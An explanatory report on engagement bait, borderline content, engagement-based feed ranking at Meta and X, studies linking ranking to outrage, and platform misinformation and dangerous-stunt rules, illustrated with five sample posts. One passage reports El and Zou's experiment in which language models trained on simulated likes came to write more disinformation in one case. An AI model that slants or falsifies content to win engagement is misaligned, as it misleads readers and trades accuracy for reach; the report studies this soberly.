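# Engagement bait and borderline content that platform rules allow

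## What engagement bait, borderline content and platform rules are

Engagement bait is a social media post written more to draw likes, comments or shares than to inform readers. Borderline content comes close to breaking a platform's rules without breaking them. Both are common on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and their rivals. These platforms' published rules forbid threats, scams and nudity, among other things, but contain no general ban on posts that are one-sided, alarming or irritating. The companies also sort posts partly by how much reaction they expect, so a post that follows the rules but does its readers no good can still reach millions of people.

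### How a feed orders posts

A feed ranker is software that chooses which posts a user sees, and in what order, because most people follow more accounts than they can read. The June 2026 version of *Facebook Feed AI system*, by Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, lists four steps for posts from the friends, Pages and groups that a user follows. The system first gathers every post the user might see, except those Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. It then looks at signals about each post, such as who wrote it and how many of the user's friends liked it, and a lightweight model narrows the selection to roughly 500. Other models predict whether the user will scroll past a post, open it full screen or follow its link. Finally, the system combines these predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it.

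A fuller list of predictions from Meta includes the chance that a user will comment on a post, share it or linger on it, and the chance that the post is "problematic" and should get less distribution. Meta also surveys users on whether a post was worth their time, so reactions aren't the only input. But most of the predictions on the list concern what users do with a post, which gives a writer who wants reach a reason to provoke those actions.

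This kind of ranker is an engagement optimiser, which is any system tuned to raise likes, replies, shares or viewing time. A language model trained to write posts that people will like is also one.

### What can happen to a post

Community standards are a platform's published rules on what users may not post. Meta's *Community Standards* cover Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads worldwide, and they apply to all posts, including AI-generated ones. Each section opens with a rationale, then lists what Meta does not allow and what it allows only with extra context, behind a warning screen or for adults. The company says it limits expression only to protect authenticity, safety, privacy or dignity. It leaves up some rule-breaking posts because they are newsworthy, and it may remove ambiguous posts when the context makes their meaning clear.

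A platform can remove a post, demote it, or leave it alone. A demoted post stays up but reaches fewer people, because the platform ranks it lower or keeps it out of recommendations. If the platform leaves a post alone, its reach depends on its normal ranking. Meta's *Taking action* describes the company's approach as "remove, reduce and inform", where informing means adding a warning or a note from other users. A post that gets only such a label belongs with those left alone, because its place in the feed can stay the same.

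Removal gets most of the public attention, but demotion may well affect more posts. In 2021, President Biden accused Facebook of "killing people" by letting vaccine misinformation spread. According to *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning* (Gillespie, 2022), the company replied that since the start of the pandemic it had removed over 18 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation, and had labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million. That is about nine demotions for every removal, though on one topic in unusual years. Users can see when a post is removed, but Gillespie points out that they can rarely confirm a demotion because a post has no normal reach to compare with.

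Platforms demote some posts because they consider them low quality, and others because they suspect a violation. A classifier (a program that sorts posts into categories) estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, and this estimate is called a violation score. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* list content "likely violating" the standards, so a post can lose some of its audience on suspicion alone. How much it loses may depend on how confident the systems are and on the poster's past violations, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*.

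### Bait, borderline content and permitted harm

Platforms usually define engagement bait narrowly, as a post that explicitly asks for likes, votes, tags, shares or comments. *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) announced that Facebook would start demoting such posts, and gave the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" It said the tactic exploits the ranking system, because posts that beg for likes get more of them and so reach more people. The definition in Meta's *Engagement Bait* excludes posts with a specific call to action, such as finding a missing person, raising money or sharing a petition. It also excludes posts that ask people to show whether they support an issue, which looks like a broad exception.

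In the broad sense, engagement bait is any post designed to provoke a reaction rather than to inform. This includes sensational claims and clickbait, which Meta lists beside engagement bait among the low-quality content it reduces. It also includes rage bait. *Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is "rage bait"* (Oxford University Press, 2025) defines this as online content "deliberately designed to elicit anger or outrage", typically to increase traffic or engagement. People comment on rage bait even when it contains no request to the reader.

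Borderline content is harder to define. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019) described it as content that "brushes up against our policies, but doesn't quite cross the line". Meta's examples are a sexually suggestive photo, profanity, borderline hate speech and gory images. In *Moderating borderline content while respecting fundamental values*, the law scholars Macdonald and Vaughan (2023) object that definitions like these establish little beyond the fact that the platform allows the content, leaving unclear what makes a video "close" to the line. They attribute this to the term covering many unrelated things. Gillespie dislikes the "borderline" metaphor because it treats complicated social behaviour as points on a single line from acceptable to unacceptable, neatly divided by a rule.

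Engagement bait shows why he has a point. Meta demotes the Aries post because users find it spammy, not because it is a milder version of anything in the rules on violence or hate. A true story told in a misleading way can be just as far from breaking any safety rule, and a writer can make the post worse by slanting the story more without bringing it any closer to breaking one.

We therefore use a broader term, permitted harmful content, for anything that does some harm but breaks no removal rule, whether or not it comes close to breaking one. This includes a borderline post if it hurts someone, and a misleading story that comes nowhere near breaking a rule. It probably doesn't include the Aries post, unless wasting a few seconds of a reader's time counts as harm.

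### Unlawful, against the rules, harmful

A post can be unlawful, against the platform's rules, or harmful, but being one of these doesn't necessarily make it the others. A credible threat to kill a politician is normally all three. Adult nudity is lawful in many countries, but Meta's rules restrict it, and an adult who seeks it out may not be harmed.

Other posts break a law but no platform rule. Meta checks a reported post against its own standards before it considers the legal complaint, according to its *How we assess reports of content violating local law*. If the post passes, Meta may still restrict it in the country where it is allegedly illegal (*Content Restrictions Based on Local Law*). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts over 27 million such restrictions in the second half of 2025, though automatic blocking in a few countries inflates the total.

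A post that is unlawful, or that a government says is unlawful, can still follow platform rules and be harmless or even useful. Meta's *Case studies* describe an example from August 2026, when Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Threads restrict the spread of posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta concluded that the posts broke none of its standards and did not even qualify for demotion. It still took the topics off the Trending Now list in Vietnam, but left the posts in people's feeds.

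That leaves posts that are harmful but break neither the law nor the platform's rules. People in the field call them "lawful but awful", and the British government called them "legal but harmful". An early version of its Online Safety Bill would have required some services to assess the risk that such content posed to adults and to state how they dealt with it. This duty was removed as the bill went through Parliament, partly because harm was hard to define, according to Macdonald and Vaughan. They cite a study that found nearly 100 different online harms in eight official UK reports.

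Laws and community standards are written down, but nobody has written an agreed list of harms. Two people who agree on what a rule covers may still disagree about whether a given post hurts anyone. Proof that a post breaks no rule is therefore not evidence that it is harmless, and a moderator might not remove a post even if it is proven harmful.

### Posts that no rule covers and posts that enforcement misses

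A harmful post may stay up either because no rule covers it or because the platform failed to enforce a rule that does.

AFP's *Watchdog* (2026) reports on a study of abuse on Meta's platforms by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The study found comments inciting violence against President Trump, including one that he "deserves a bullet through his head." This is an example of failure to act, since Meta's standards already ban threats and no new rule is needed to deal with that comment. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the study counted 7,600 comments containing violent threats against lawmakers after Meta changed its policy, up from 1,800 before. The group blames the company's decision to scale back proactive enforcement.

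Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025." Prevalence is the share of all views that go to content breaking a given rule. Both sides could be right, because the campaigners counted comments aimed at politicians, while Meta measures views across a whole platform. Hateful conduct is also a different category from threats.

Prevalence figures tend to be small. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15% to 0.16% at the end of 2025. These figures cover only the rule-breaking content that enforcement missed, not all the bad material on the platform. A post that no rule covers adds nothing to prevalence, however many people see it and whatever it does to them, so a platform could lower its prevalence by repealing a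 rule.

Platforms also mistakenly act against content that their rules allow. Meta put its precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook, so roughly one action in eleven was a mistake.

Better classifiers and more reviewers would catch more of the rule-breaking posts that moderation now misses. They would not affect harmful posts that no rule covers, which will stay up at full reach until the platform writes a new rule or decides to demote them. Any estimate of how much harm moderation could prevent therefore depends on what share of harmful posts break existing rules.

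### Simulated platforms and five sample posts

The division matters for recent AI experiments that use a testbed, a simulated social media setting in which simulated users judge AI-written posts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write posts from news articles, had another model play twenty characters who picked the post they would "like", and trained the writers on the winning posts. They counted harmful posts with probes, which are questions about each post that a language model answers. After one form of this training, the share of posts that a probe flagged as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for one model and fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for the other. Nothing in the set-up removes or demotes a post. A real platform would take down some of the flagged posts, show others to fewer people and leave the rest alone, and posts that lost their audience would get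 fewer likes. The probe's count therefore doesn't measure how many of the flagged posts would have reached readers.

Five posts make the problem concrete.

- A page states an opinion and adds "comment YES if you agree". It asks outright for comments, so it looks like engagement bait in the narrow sense. If the opinion concerns a public issue, though, Meta's exception for showing support may let it through.
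- A user tells a true anecdote about a crime by one immigrant, framed to leave readers furious at immigrants in general. Every fact in it checks out. This is rage bait, and it asks for nothing.
- A news page runs the headline "Healthy teacher, 41, dies a week after starting new allergy drug". The headline is accurate. Nothing links the drug to the death, but many readers will infer that something does.
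- A post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gives the death toll as 80 where the source article says at least 78. This one is real output from El and Zou's testbed, where the probe for disinformation looks for any number that the source does not contain.
- A video post glamorises a dangerous stunt, such as riding on the roof of a moving train. El and Zou's probe for unsafe encouragement names "dangerous stunts" alongside violence and trespassing. Of the five, this post sits nearest to a platform's safety rules, and it may fall under one.

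## Why engagement ranking favours outrage and sensational claims

The anecdote about a crime by an immigrant, one of the five sample posts, contains no request for a reaction. On a feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions, it could still outrank a post that the same readers like much more. X, formerly Twitter, provides the clearest view of how this happens because in August 2026 it published the code for its main feed, including the weights it gives to different reactions.

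### From predicted reactions to a ranked feed

X's For You feed starts by gathering a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows and others from a search for promising posts by strangers, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the published code. A model then predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of about sixty actions on each post, such as liking it, replying, copying its link, muting its author or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

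**score = Σ w(a) × P(a)**

Here *a* is an action, P(a) is the predicted probability that this user will take it on this post, and w(a) is the weight X gives that action. The system then adjusts the scores. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and it marks down the second and later posts by the same author. It then sorts the posts, keeps the top 50 and shows about 35, because a separate visibility check drops some.

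Social Media Today lists the main weights as of August 2026. A like was worth 0.5, a repost about 1, a reply about 5 and copying the link about 20. Negative reactions had much larger negative weights: −43 for tapping "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. JOPR explains that the formula multiplies these weights by the predicted probability of each reaction and doesn't count actual likes or reports, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a small weight would give them almost no influence.

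The table below scores two posts for one user: the crime anecdote and a set of photos of a reopened library. Both come from accounts that the user follows but that don't follow the user back. The weights are X's, and the probabilities are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Crime anecdote | Library photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% → 0.020 | 20% → 0.100 |
| Reply | 5 | 6% → 0.300 | 1% → 0.050 |
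| Repost | 1 | 1% → 0.010 | 2% → 0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.2% → −0.086 | 0.1% → −0.043 |
| **Score** | | **0.244** | **0.127** |

The anecdote scores nearly twice as high as the library, although the user is five times as likely to like the library. If X cut the reply weight from 5 to 1, the anecdote would score 0.004 and the library 0.087. The library ranks higher once the reply weight falls below about 2.7. JOPR lists no action that separates a grateful reply from a furious one, so "thank you" and "you should be ashamed" count the same.

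The negative weights offer some protection. If the user had a 0.5% chance of tapping "not interested" on the anecdote, rather than 0.2%, its score would fall to 0.115 and the library post would rank above it. But this only works if annoyed users tap the button. A user who argues with the post instead makes the system more likely to show similar posts.

Sensational claims can rank highly in the same way, through actions other than replies. The headline about the teacher and the allergy drug may attract few replies, but a reader might well copy the link for a relative who takes the drug. A 1% chance of that adds 0.2 to the score, as much as a 40% chance of a like.

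X often changes the weights its ranking algorithm gives to different kinds of engagement. In the version Twitter released in March 2023, a reply was worth 13.5 and a like 0.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that platforms change such weights frequently, and that Twitter had already updated its weights file once since releasing it.

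A recent change at X comes close to testing this arithmetic. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of people seeing rage bait, and that the company knew angry replies were spreading it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that X then gave the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. The change in the published code is smaller. It adds 15 points to the usual reply weight of 5, and only for original posts between people who follow each other. In the example, library photos from such a friend would score 0.277 and beat the anecdote, whose score would stay the same. Bier gave no data for the tenfold fall, so it deserves some caution, but his account of the cause is easier to believe because it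 doesn't flatter the company.

X has kept adjusting the system since. By December 2026 a like was worth 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by a user named Mick. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and according to its description, predicted replies don't count for these posts. Mick could not confirm that this part was live. It is unclear whether the label would catch an anecdote that provokes replies without asking for any. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* also pointed out that outsiders can't check that the published code is the code X runs.

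### The engagement curve of 2018

A formula like this only favours provocative posts if people react to them more. In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, a November 2018 note, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company's research suggested people engage more on average with a post as it gets close to the line of what the rules allow, "no matter where we draw the lines". He wrote that this held even when people said afterwards that they didn't like the content. A copy of the note appears in an email released by the Dutch health ministry (Ministerie van VWS, 2020).

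His examples were photos with revealing clothes or suggestive poses and offensive posts that fell short of Facebook's definition of hate speech, both of which he said got more engagement than average. He thought the pattern might extend to the groups people join and the pages they follow.

If Zuckerberg was right, a stricter rule wouldn't solve the problem. Banning the most provocative posts would give the next most provocative the advantage, and writers would aim for the new limit. He proposed demoting posts near the limit instead, so that writers who approached it would reach fewer people.

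Facebook published very little to support the claim. Its note came with two graphs, which Packt Hub described at the time, one showing the natural pattern and the other the pattern after demotion. The note contains no named study, sample size or effect size, and no explanation of how the company measured a post's distance from a rule.

Zuckerberg's phrase "no matter where" is also ambiguous. People may simply react more to more extreme posts, in which case the most engaging posts a platform allows will sit just under the line, wherever it is drawn. Or people may be drawn to a post because it is nearly forbidden. To show this second effect, Facebook would have had to move a rule and see whether the peak in engagement moved with it, and the note reports no such test. The first explanation is simpler, much easier to believe, and enough for Zuckerberg's argument.

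Even the simpler version relies on the single scale that Gillespie criticises. Such a scale works fairly well for nudity but badly for clickbait and misinformation, which Zuckerberg named as the company's main focus. For such posts, his claim amounts to saying that sensational content gets more engagement, regardless of how close it comes to breaking the rules.

Later studies have tested this looser claim, mostly for hostile content. They measure toxicity, anger or partisanship rather than how close content comes to breaking a platform's rules, so Facebook's own account is still the only evidence for the curve itself.

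### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Studies that find more engagement with hostile posts do not prove that the hostility causes it, because angry people may both seek out angry posts and use social media more. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. Participants installed a browser extension that tracked their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid toxic text on all three sites for six weeks.

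*How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025), by one of the four economists, reports 742 participants and describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile. Such content made up only 6.6% of what people saw, according to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' 2023 draft.

In an experiment on three platforms, a browser extension hid angry posts from randomly chosen users. These users spent less time on the platforms, consumed less content and saw fewer adverts than the comparison group. They also shifted some of their activity to platforms where the extension hid nothing. Because users were assigned to the groups at random, an existing taste for angry posts can't explain the difference.

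Consumption may have fallen partly because removing one post in fifteen left less to read. But in a separate survey experiment, the economists also found that toxic content made people curious and so more likely to engage. Curiosity would explain why people engage with posts they dislike. Someone who sees an argument under a post may open the comments to find out what was said, then regret it. Rizzi and Stalinski (2025) likewise warn in *Toxic Content and Engagement* that engagement with toxic posts doesn't show that users are satisfied or better off.

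The participants who saw less toxicity also wrote less toxic posts. On a real platform this effect could reinforce itself, because hostile posts lead some readers to write their own, which the ranker can then show to others. The platform has a financial reason not to interfere, since the same experiment found that less toxicity meant fewer advert views.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this engagement came from posts that the rules allow, because the extension selected posts by toxicity and didn't check them against any platform's community standards. It probably hid some harassment that the platforms had failed to remove and some ordinary rudeness that they permit.

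### Hostility in ranked feeds

If hostile posts get more reactions, a feed that ranks by reactions should contain more hostility than one that doesn't. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

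The researchers compared each user's ranked feed with the latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. People choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order. The comparison let the researchers see what the ranking added.

Engagement ranking added a good deal of anger. The researchers give their results in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings of the unranked tweets varied. The ranked tweets scored 0.24 higher for both partisanship and hostility towards people on the other political side. Among political tweets, the ranked ones scored 0.75 higher for the anger that writers expressed and 0.37 higher for the anger that readers felt. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, after seeing the ranked tweets.

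Ranking also made people slightly happier, by 0.12, so it seems to favour strong feeling in general, and anger by far the most when the subject is politics. GPT-4, a language model, labelled the same tweets with broadly similar results, so it is less likely that readers simply saw hostility wherever they disagreed.

The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The ranked tweets scored slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but the ranked political tweets scored 0.18 lower than the unranked political tweets. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer, so the company couldn't tell from time spent that users wanted the ranked political tweets less.

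Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked posts by what people say they want. It showed each user the ten tweets they wanted most, out of the twenty or so they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. People apparently object to hostility mostly when it is aimed at their own side. The simulation may have had few civil posts from opponents to offer, because it chose from only about twenty tweets per user, half of which the engagement ranking had picked.

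The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the study covered a single point in time. The ranker had also probably already influenced the unranked feed used as a baseline, because people follow accounts that it has shown them and writers learn which posts do well. If so, the comparison understates the ranker's long-run effect.

Researchers have also seen this on Bluesky, a rival to Twitter. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports on a study there in which engagement-based ranking amplified toxic political content. A chronological feed and one designed to diversify posts both exposed users to less of it and still gave them a good experience.

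### Replies to posts that users disagree with

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at which reactions are responsible. The researchers recruited 715 Americans who used X actively in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant filled in a questionnaire based on a standard psychological list of 19 values, including tolerance, dominance and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the participant's For You feed and Following feed, the second of which draws on accounts the user has chosen. The researchers then compared the values expressed in the posts with those the user reported.

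Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect the values a user claimed to hold, but the ranking was more likely to promote posts to the user's For You feed if they clashed with those values than if they agreed with them.

Replies seem to be the explanation. Participants mostly liked and reposted, but Epstein told 404 Media that the meaningful mismatch appeared in the posts they replied to. Stanford HAI's own summary, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says that users engage more with disagreeable posts than with agreeable ones. That seems too strong as a claim about all engagement, because replies made up only 6.8% of interactions.

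A rare reaction can still have a large influence if its weight is high. Suppose that 6.8% of a user's reactions are replies, the rest are likes, and the model predicts both accurately. At the weights of August 2026, replies would supply about 42% of the total score. The participants used X almost two years earlier, when the weights may have been different, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible. Bier's remarks about the reply predictor make the explanation more plausible.

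The mismatch appeared across the political spectrum but was stronger for Democrats, who often replied to posts that clashed with their values and then got more of them. Epstein suggested that X may have had more right-wing content or that Democrats may have been more inclined to argue with posts they disagreed with, but did not choose between the two explanations. If the supply of right-wing posts was the main cause, part of the difference between the parties comes from who was posting on X, and changing the reply weight wouldn't remove that part.

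Epstein calls the study observational. It did not vary the reply weight between participants, so the loop in which angry replies lead to an angrier feed is inferred from the observed pattern.

An earlier paper, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), reported a milder result. Participants set up feeds according to values they chose themselves, using a language model to label the values in each post. The resulting order had no correlation with the order of their existing engagement-based feeds. This suggests that engagement ranking is unrelated to what people value, rather than opposed to it.

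### What a reaction reveals

A reaction to a post is poor evidence about the person who reacted, so the fact that a feed promotes posts people argue with does not by itself show that the feed harms them. A pharmacist might reply to the allergy-drug headline to explain that nothing links the drug to the death. Someone else replies to political posts because he enjoys arguing, and a third person likes everything her sister writes out of habit. The ranker predicts how likely each of them is to react but has no record of why they do.

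Asking people what they want also has problems. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should put first, so they didn't think their own clicks showed what a feed should prioritise. They also judged a feed as a whole, by its balance and range of views, which Milli and colleagues' question about one tweet at a time would miss. A reader might want none of ten tweets from the other party and still want a feed that includes some of them.

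Content that clashes with a user's values doesn't necessarily harm them. Somebody who cares little for tradition may see a cousin's church wedding without being harmed. An accurate report of a scandal in a reader's own party may clash with many of the reader's values, but it's probably among the more useful things in the feed. Epstein described a feed that only reflects its user's values as "a very scary and dark reality", though he suspects that many people would choose a varied feed if asked.

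A post that fits a reader's values can also do damage. The allergy-drug headline may suit someone who values health and caution, and still persuade them to stop taking a medicine they need.

Milli and colleagues found that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, which is the closest these studies come to showing harm. They measured this immediately after each tweet. It is much less clear whether such feelings last, and large trials on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on how users felt about the other side.

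The evidence is also much weaker for misleading claims than for outrage. The evidence on outrage is fairly strong, because a randomised experiment, an audit of real feeds and a former X executive all indicate that engagement ranking favours it. The evidence on misleading claims consists mainly of the formula and Facebook's 2018 statement about clickbait and misinformation. The studies of toxicity, anger and values didn't test whether posts were true, and a post's tone doesn't show whether it is accurate. The allergy-drug headline, for example, is neither rude nor angry, so the extension used in the toxicity experiment could have left it visible.

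## What platforms remove and where their rules stop

A moderator can remove the allergy-drug headline only if it breaks a rule, and such a rule is hard to find. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X ban misleading posts only when they contain particular kinds of falsehood that could lead to particular kinds of harm, and a sensational post can easily avoid both.

### The parts of a removal rule

A removal rule usually names a harm, lists the elements that a post must contain, and allows some exceptions. For example, a post breaks the physical harm rule in Meta's *Misinformation* only if it makes a claim that an authoritative third party has found false and that Meta's expert partners have concluded is likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent violence or physical harm.

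Meta may also remove an "unverifiable rumour" that hasn't been proven false, such as one that nobody can trace or that is too vague to debunk. In a country at risk of violence, for example, it may remove unrelated footage that someone presents as showing a local attack.

Exceptions can be very specific. Meta removes the claim that the polio vaccine does nothing to prevent polio, but leaves up the claim that the flu vaccine doesn't stop people catching flu. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* has broader exceptions. YouTube may leave up a banned claim in a campaign speech or public hearing, in a video meant to rebut it, or in a speaker's account of their own experience of a vaccine.

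The platform must also decide how sure it has to be that a post breaks its rules before it acts. TikTok's automated systems check each post before it goes up, according to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). If they find a possible violation, TikTok removes the post automatically when it has "a high degree of confidence" and otherwise sends it to a human moderator. TikTok uses automatic removal for the clearest cases, such as nudity, and has specialist moderators for misinformation.

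Raising this threshold on the violation score reduces mistaken removals but leaves up more posts that break the rule. Suppose a classifier accurately gives 1,000 posts a 95% chance of breaking the rule and another 1,000 a 70% chance. A platform that removes everything above 60% takes down 1,650 posts that break the rule and 350 that don't. If it raises the threshold to 90%, it removes only 50 posts by mistake but leaves up 700 that break the rule.

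Lowering the threshold would not be a sensible way to catch the allergy-drug headline. An accurate classifier would score it close to zero no matter how many people it misled, because the score estimates whether a post breaks the rule, not whether it does harm.

### What must be false, and what harm must follow

Meta says it has no general ban on misinformation because such a ban would be unenforceable and wouldn't give users useful notice of what they may post. It reasons that the truth changes, people know different things, and the company doesn't have "perfect access to information".

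Meta removes only a few categories of misinformation. Besides its rule on physical harm, it has a list of false vaccine claims that it removes, including that vaccines cause autism, because health authorities consider these claims likely to lead directly to "imminent vaccine refusals". It removes promotions of "miracle cures" such as bleach when the recommended use is likely to cause serious injury or death. It also removes false claims about when, where and how to vote because of the harm to the election, even if nobody is in physical danger. For all other misinformation, Meta relies on labels, added context and reduced distribution.

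A video breaks YouTube's medical rule if it makes a claim that contradicts local health authorities' guidance on a specific condition or substance and that poses "a serious risk of egregious harm". The harm doesn't have to be imminent, so a video that recommends juice over chemotherapy breaks the rule even though the viewer might not be harmed for months. Because official guidance defines what counts as false, the same video can break the rule in one year or country and not in another.

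YouTube's rules are narrower outside medicine. Its *Misinformation policies* cover false claims that discourage people from taking part in a census, doctored footage, and old footage presented as current. The two kinds of footage break the rules only if they also carry a serious risk of egregious harm, and the doctoring must usually go beyond taking a clip out of context. Its *Elections misinformation policies* also ban content that interferes with democratic processes.

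TikTok's rule has the widest wording. TikTok defines misinformation as "false or misleading content" and bans it, whatever the poster's intention, if it could cause significant harm. Significant harm includes death, serious injury, severe psychological harm, large-scale property damage and the undermining of "fundamental social systems or institutions". TikTok also bans climate change denial, although it poses little immediate risk of injury.

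TikTok's examples suggest that it doesn't intend "misleading" and "societal harm" to cover a good deal of political content, though a moderator could stretch the terms that far. If someone selectively cites real data from a study to support a conclusion that the study contradicts, TikTok keeps the post out of its recommendations but doesn't remove it. These details come from the edition that took effect in September 2025. Some may have changed, because TikTok scheduled a replacement for September 24, 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a log of changes to platform terms.

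X has the least to enforce because its full published rules include no general rule on misinformation. X's *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits manipulated or out-of-context media that may cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm. This rule doesn't cover a false claim about a medicine in plain text. X also says it might not act when it can't reliably tell whether media are misleading.

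False claims about voting procedures break X's rules, but X might not remove them. X's *Civic Integrity* (2025) describes a label that severely restricts a post's reach, but X reserves this label for "critical escalations". Otherwise, the post may get a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate. X says these notes never lead to removal or reduced distribution.

### Why outrage and framing fall outside

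Outrage cannot be fact-checked because it is not a claim. It could break a rule on hate or threats, but only if it meets that rule's specific conditions. Under *Violence and incitement*, Meta removes incitement and credible threats, but recognises that people often express disdain by calling for violence "in non-serious and casual ways". X forbids attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, national origin or religion. TikTok allows discussion of policies that affect protected groups, as long as it contains no hateful attack. A writer can therefore make readers furious about immigration without breaking any of these rules.

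An exaggeration is a claim, but readers often don't take it literally. Meta's example of harmless misinformation is a fan who says that a team has "the worst record in the history of the sport". It would be absurd to remove that statement because it would fail a literal fact-check.

Misleading framing is harder to defend but just as hard to catch. A writer can choose true facts that lead the reader to a false conclusion, and a fact-checker who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong. The harm may also build up slowly across many posts by different people. If a reader trusts immigrants a little less after each of fifty crime stories, a rule against posts that risk imminent physical harm would not apply to any of those stories.

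Platforms could write a broader rule, such as a ban on posts that leave the average reader with a false belief. Moderators would then have to guess what readers infer and whether the inference is wrong. That would be very hard to do consistently, and it would put a good deal of ordinary journalism and campaigning at risk. Meta already gets roughly one in eleven enforcement actions on Facebook wrong, under rules that mostly list what they forbid. Negligence therefore only partly explains the gap in the rules, although the companies also have a financial reason to leave engaging posts alone.

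### Dangerous stunts

Rules on dangerous acts differ because the content doesn't have to be false. TikTok removes posts that show or promote dangerous activity by non-professionals if the activity involves "visible or imminent significant physical harm". It defines significant harm as an injury that usually needs medical treatment and may disable or disfigure, such as a broken bone, a serious burn or concussion. TikTok also says it removes posts showing activities that viewers are likely to imitate.

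If the likely injury is only a small cut or a bruise, TikTok leaves the video up for adults but keeps it out of the For You feed. It allows stunts by professionals, sometimes with a warning label, so it could treat the same jump differently depending on whether a professional or an amateur performs it. It also allows documentaries that don't encourage copying.

X's published rules prohibit encouraging suicide or self-harm but include no rule on stunts. X also prohibits using the service to further illegal activities, which might cover some trespassing videos. Meta states a general aim of removing content that could contribute to a risk to people's physical security.

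### The five sample posts

The table applies the closest rule to each of the five sample posts. The results are interpretations of the published rules, and a moderator could decide some differently.

| Post | Closest removal rule | Deciding element | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Comment YES if you agree" | Bans on fake engagement at TikTok and X | Nobody buys, trades or automates the comments | Stays up |
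| True anecdote about a crime by an immigrant | Hateful conduct, threats and incitement | The post doesn't attack immigrants as a group or call for violence | Stays up |
| Headline about the teacher and the allergy drug | Medical misinformation at Meta, YouTube and TikTok | The headline makes no false claim | Stays up |
| Quetta death toll of 80 instead of "at least 78" | Misinformation about violence or a crisis | The error is very unlikely to lead to physical harm or panic | Stays up |
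| Video glamorising a ride on a train roof | TikTok's rule on dangerous activity | An amateur risks serious injury, and viewers may copy the ride | TikTok removes it; X lists no rule on stunts |

Four of the five posts stay up, and the exception is the one whose danger a moderator can see on the screen. In these examples, the outcome depends little on the size of the harm. The headline could persuade hundreds of people to stop taking a useful drug, while the train video might not lead anyone to copy it. The five posts are illustrations rather than a sample, so they can't be used to estimate what share of harmful posts stays up in general.

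Small edits would change some of these results. If the headline said that a routine vaccine was deadly, Meta's and YouTube's rules would both list an example that applied. If it falsely said that the allergy drug was deadly, YouTube might remove it for contradicting guidance on treatment, but Meta's health list would not obviously cover it, because that list deals with vaccines, miracle cures and public health emergencies. Platforms could remove the crime anecdote if the writer urged readers to attack immigrants in the town. The Quetta post might break TikTok's rule if it falsely reported a second bomb and caused a panic.

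The anecdote is probably the most arguable case. A moderator might put it in TikTok's category for "insinuations" that may demean protected groups. But TikTok wouldn't remove it even then, because it only restricts such posts to adults and keeps them out of the For You feed.

### How the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

Platforms also change where their rules stop. Meta moved its limits substantially on January 7, 2025, when Zuckerberg announced several changes in a video. Hendrix (2025) published a transcript in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*.

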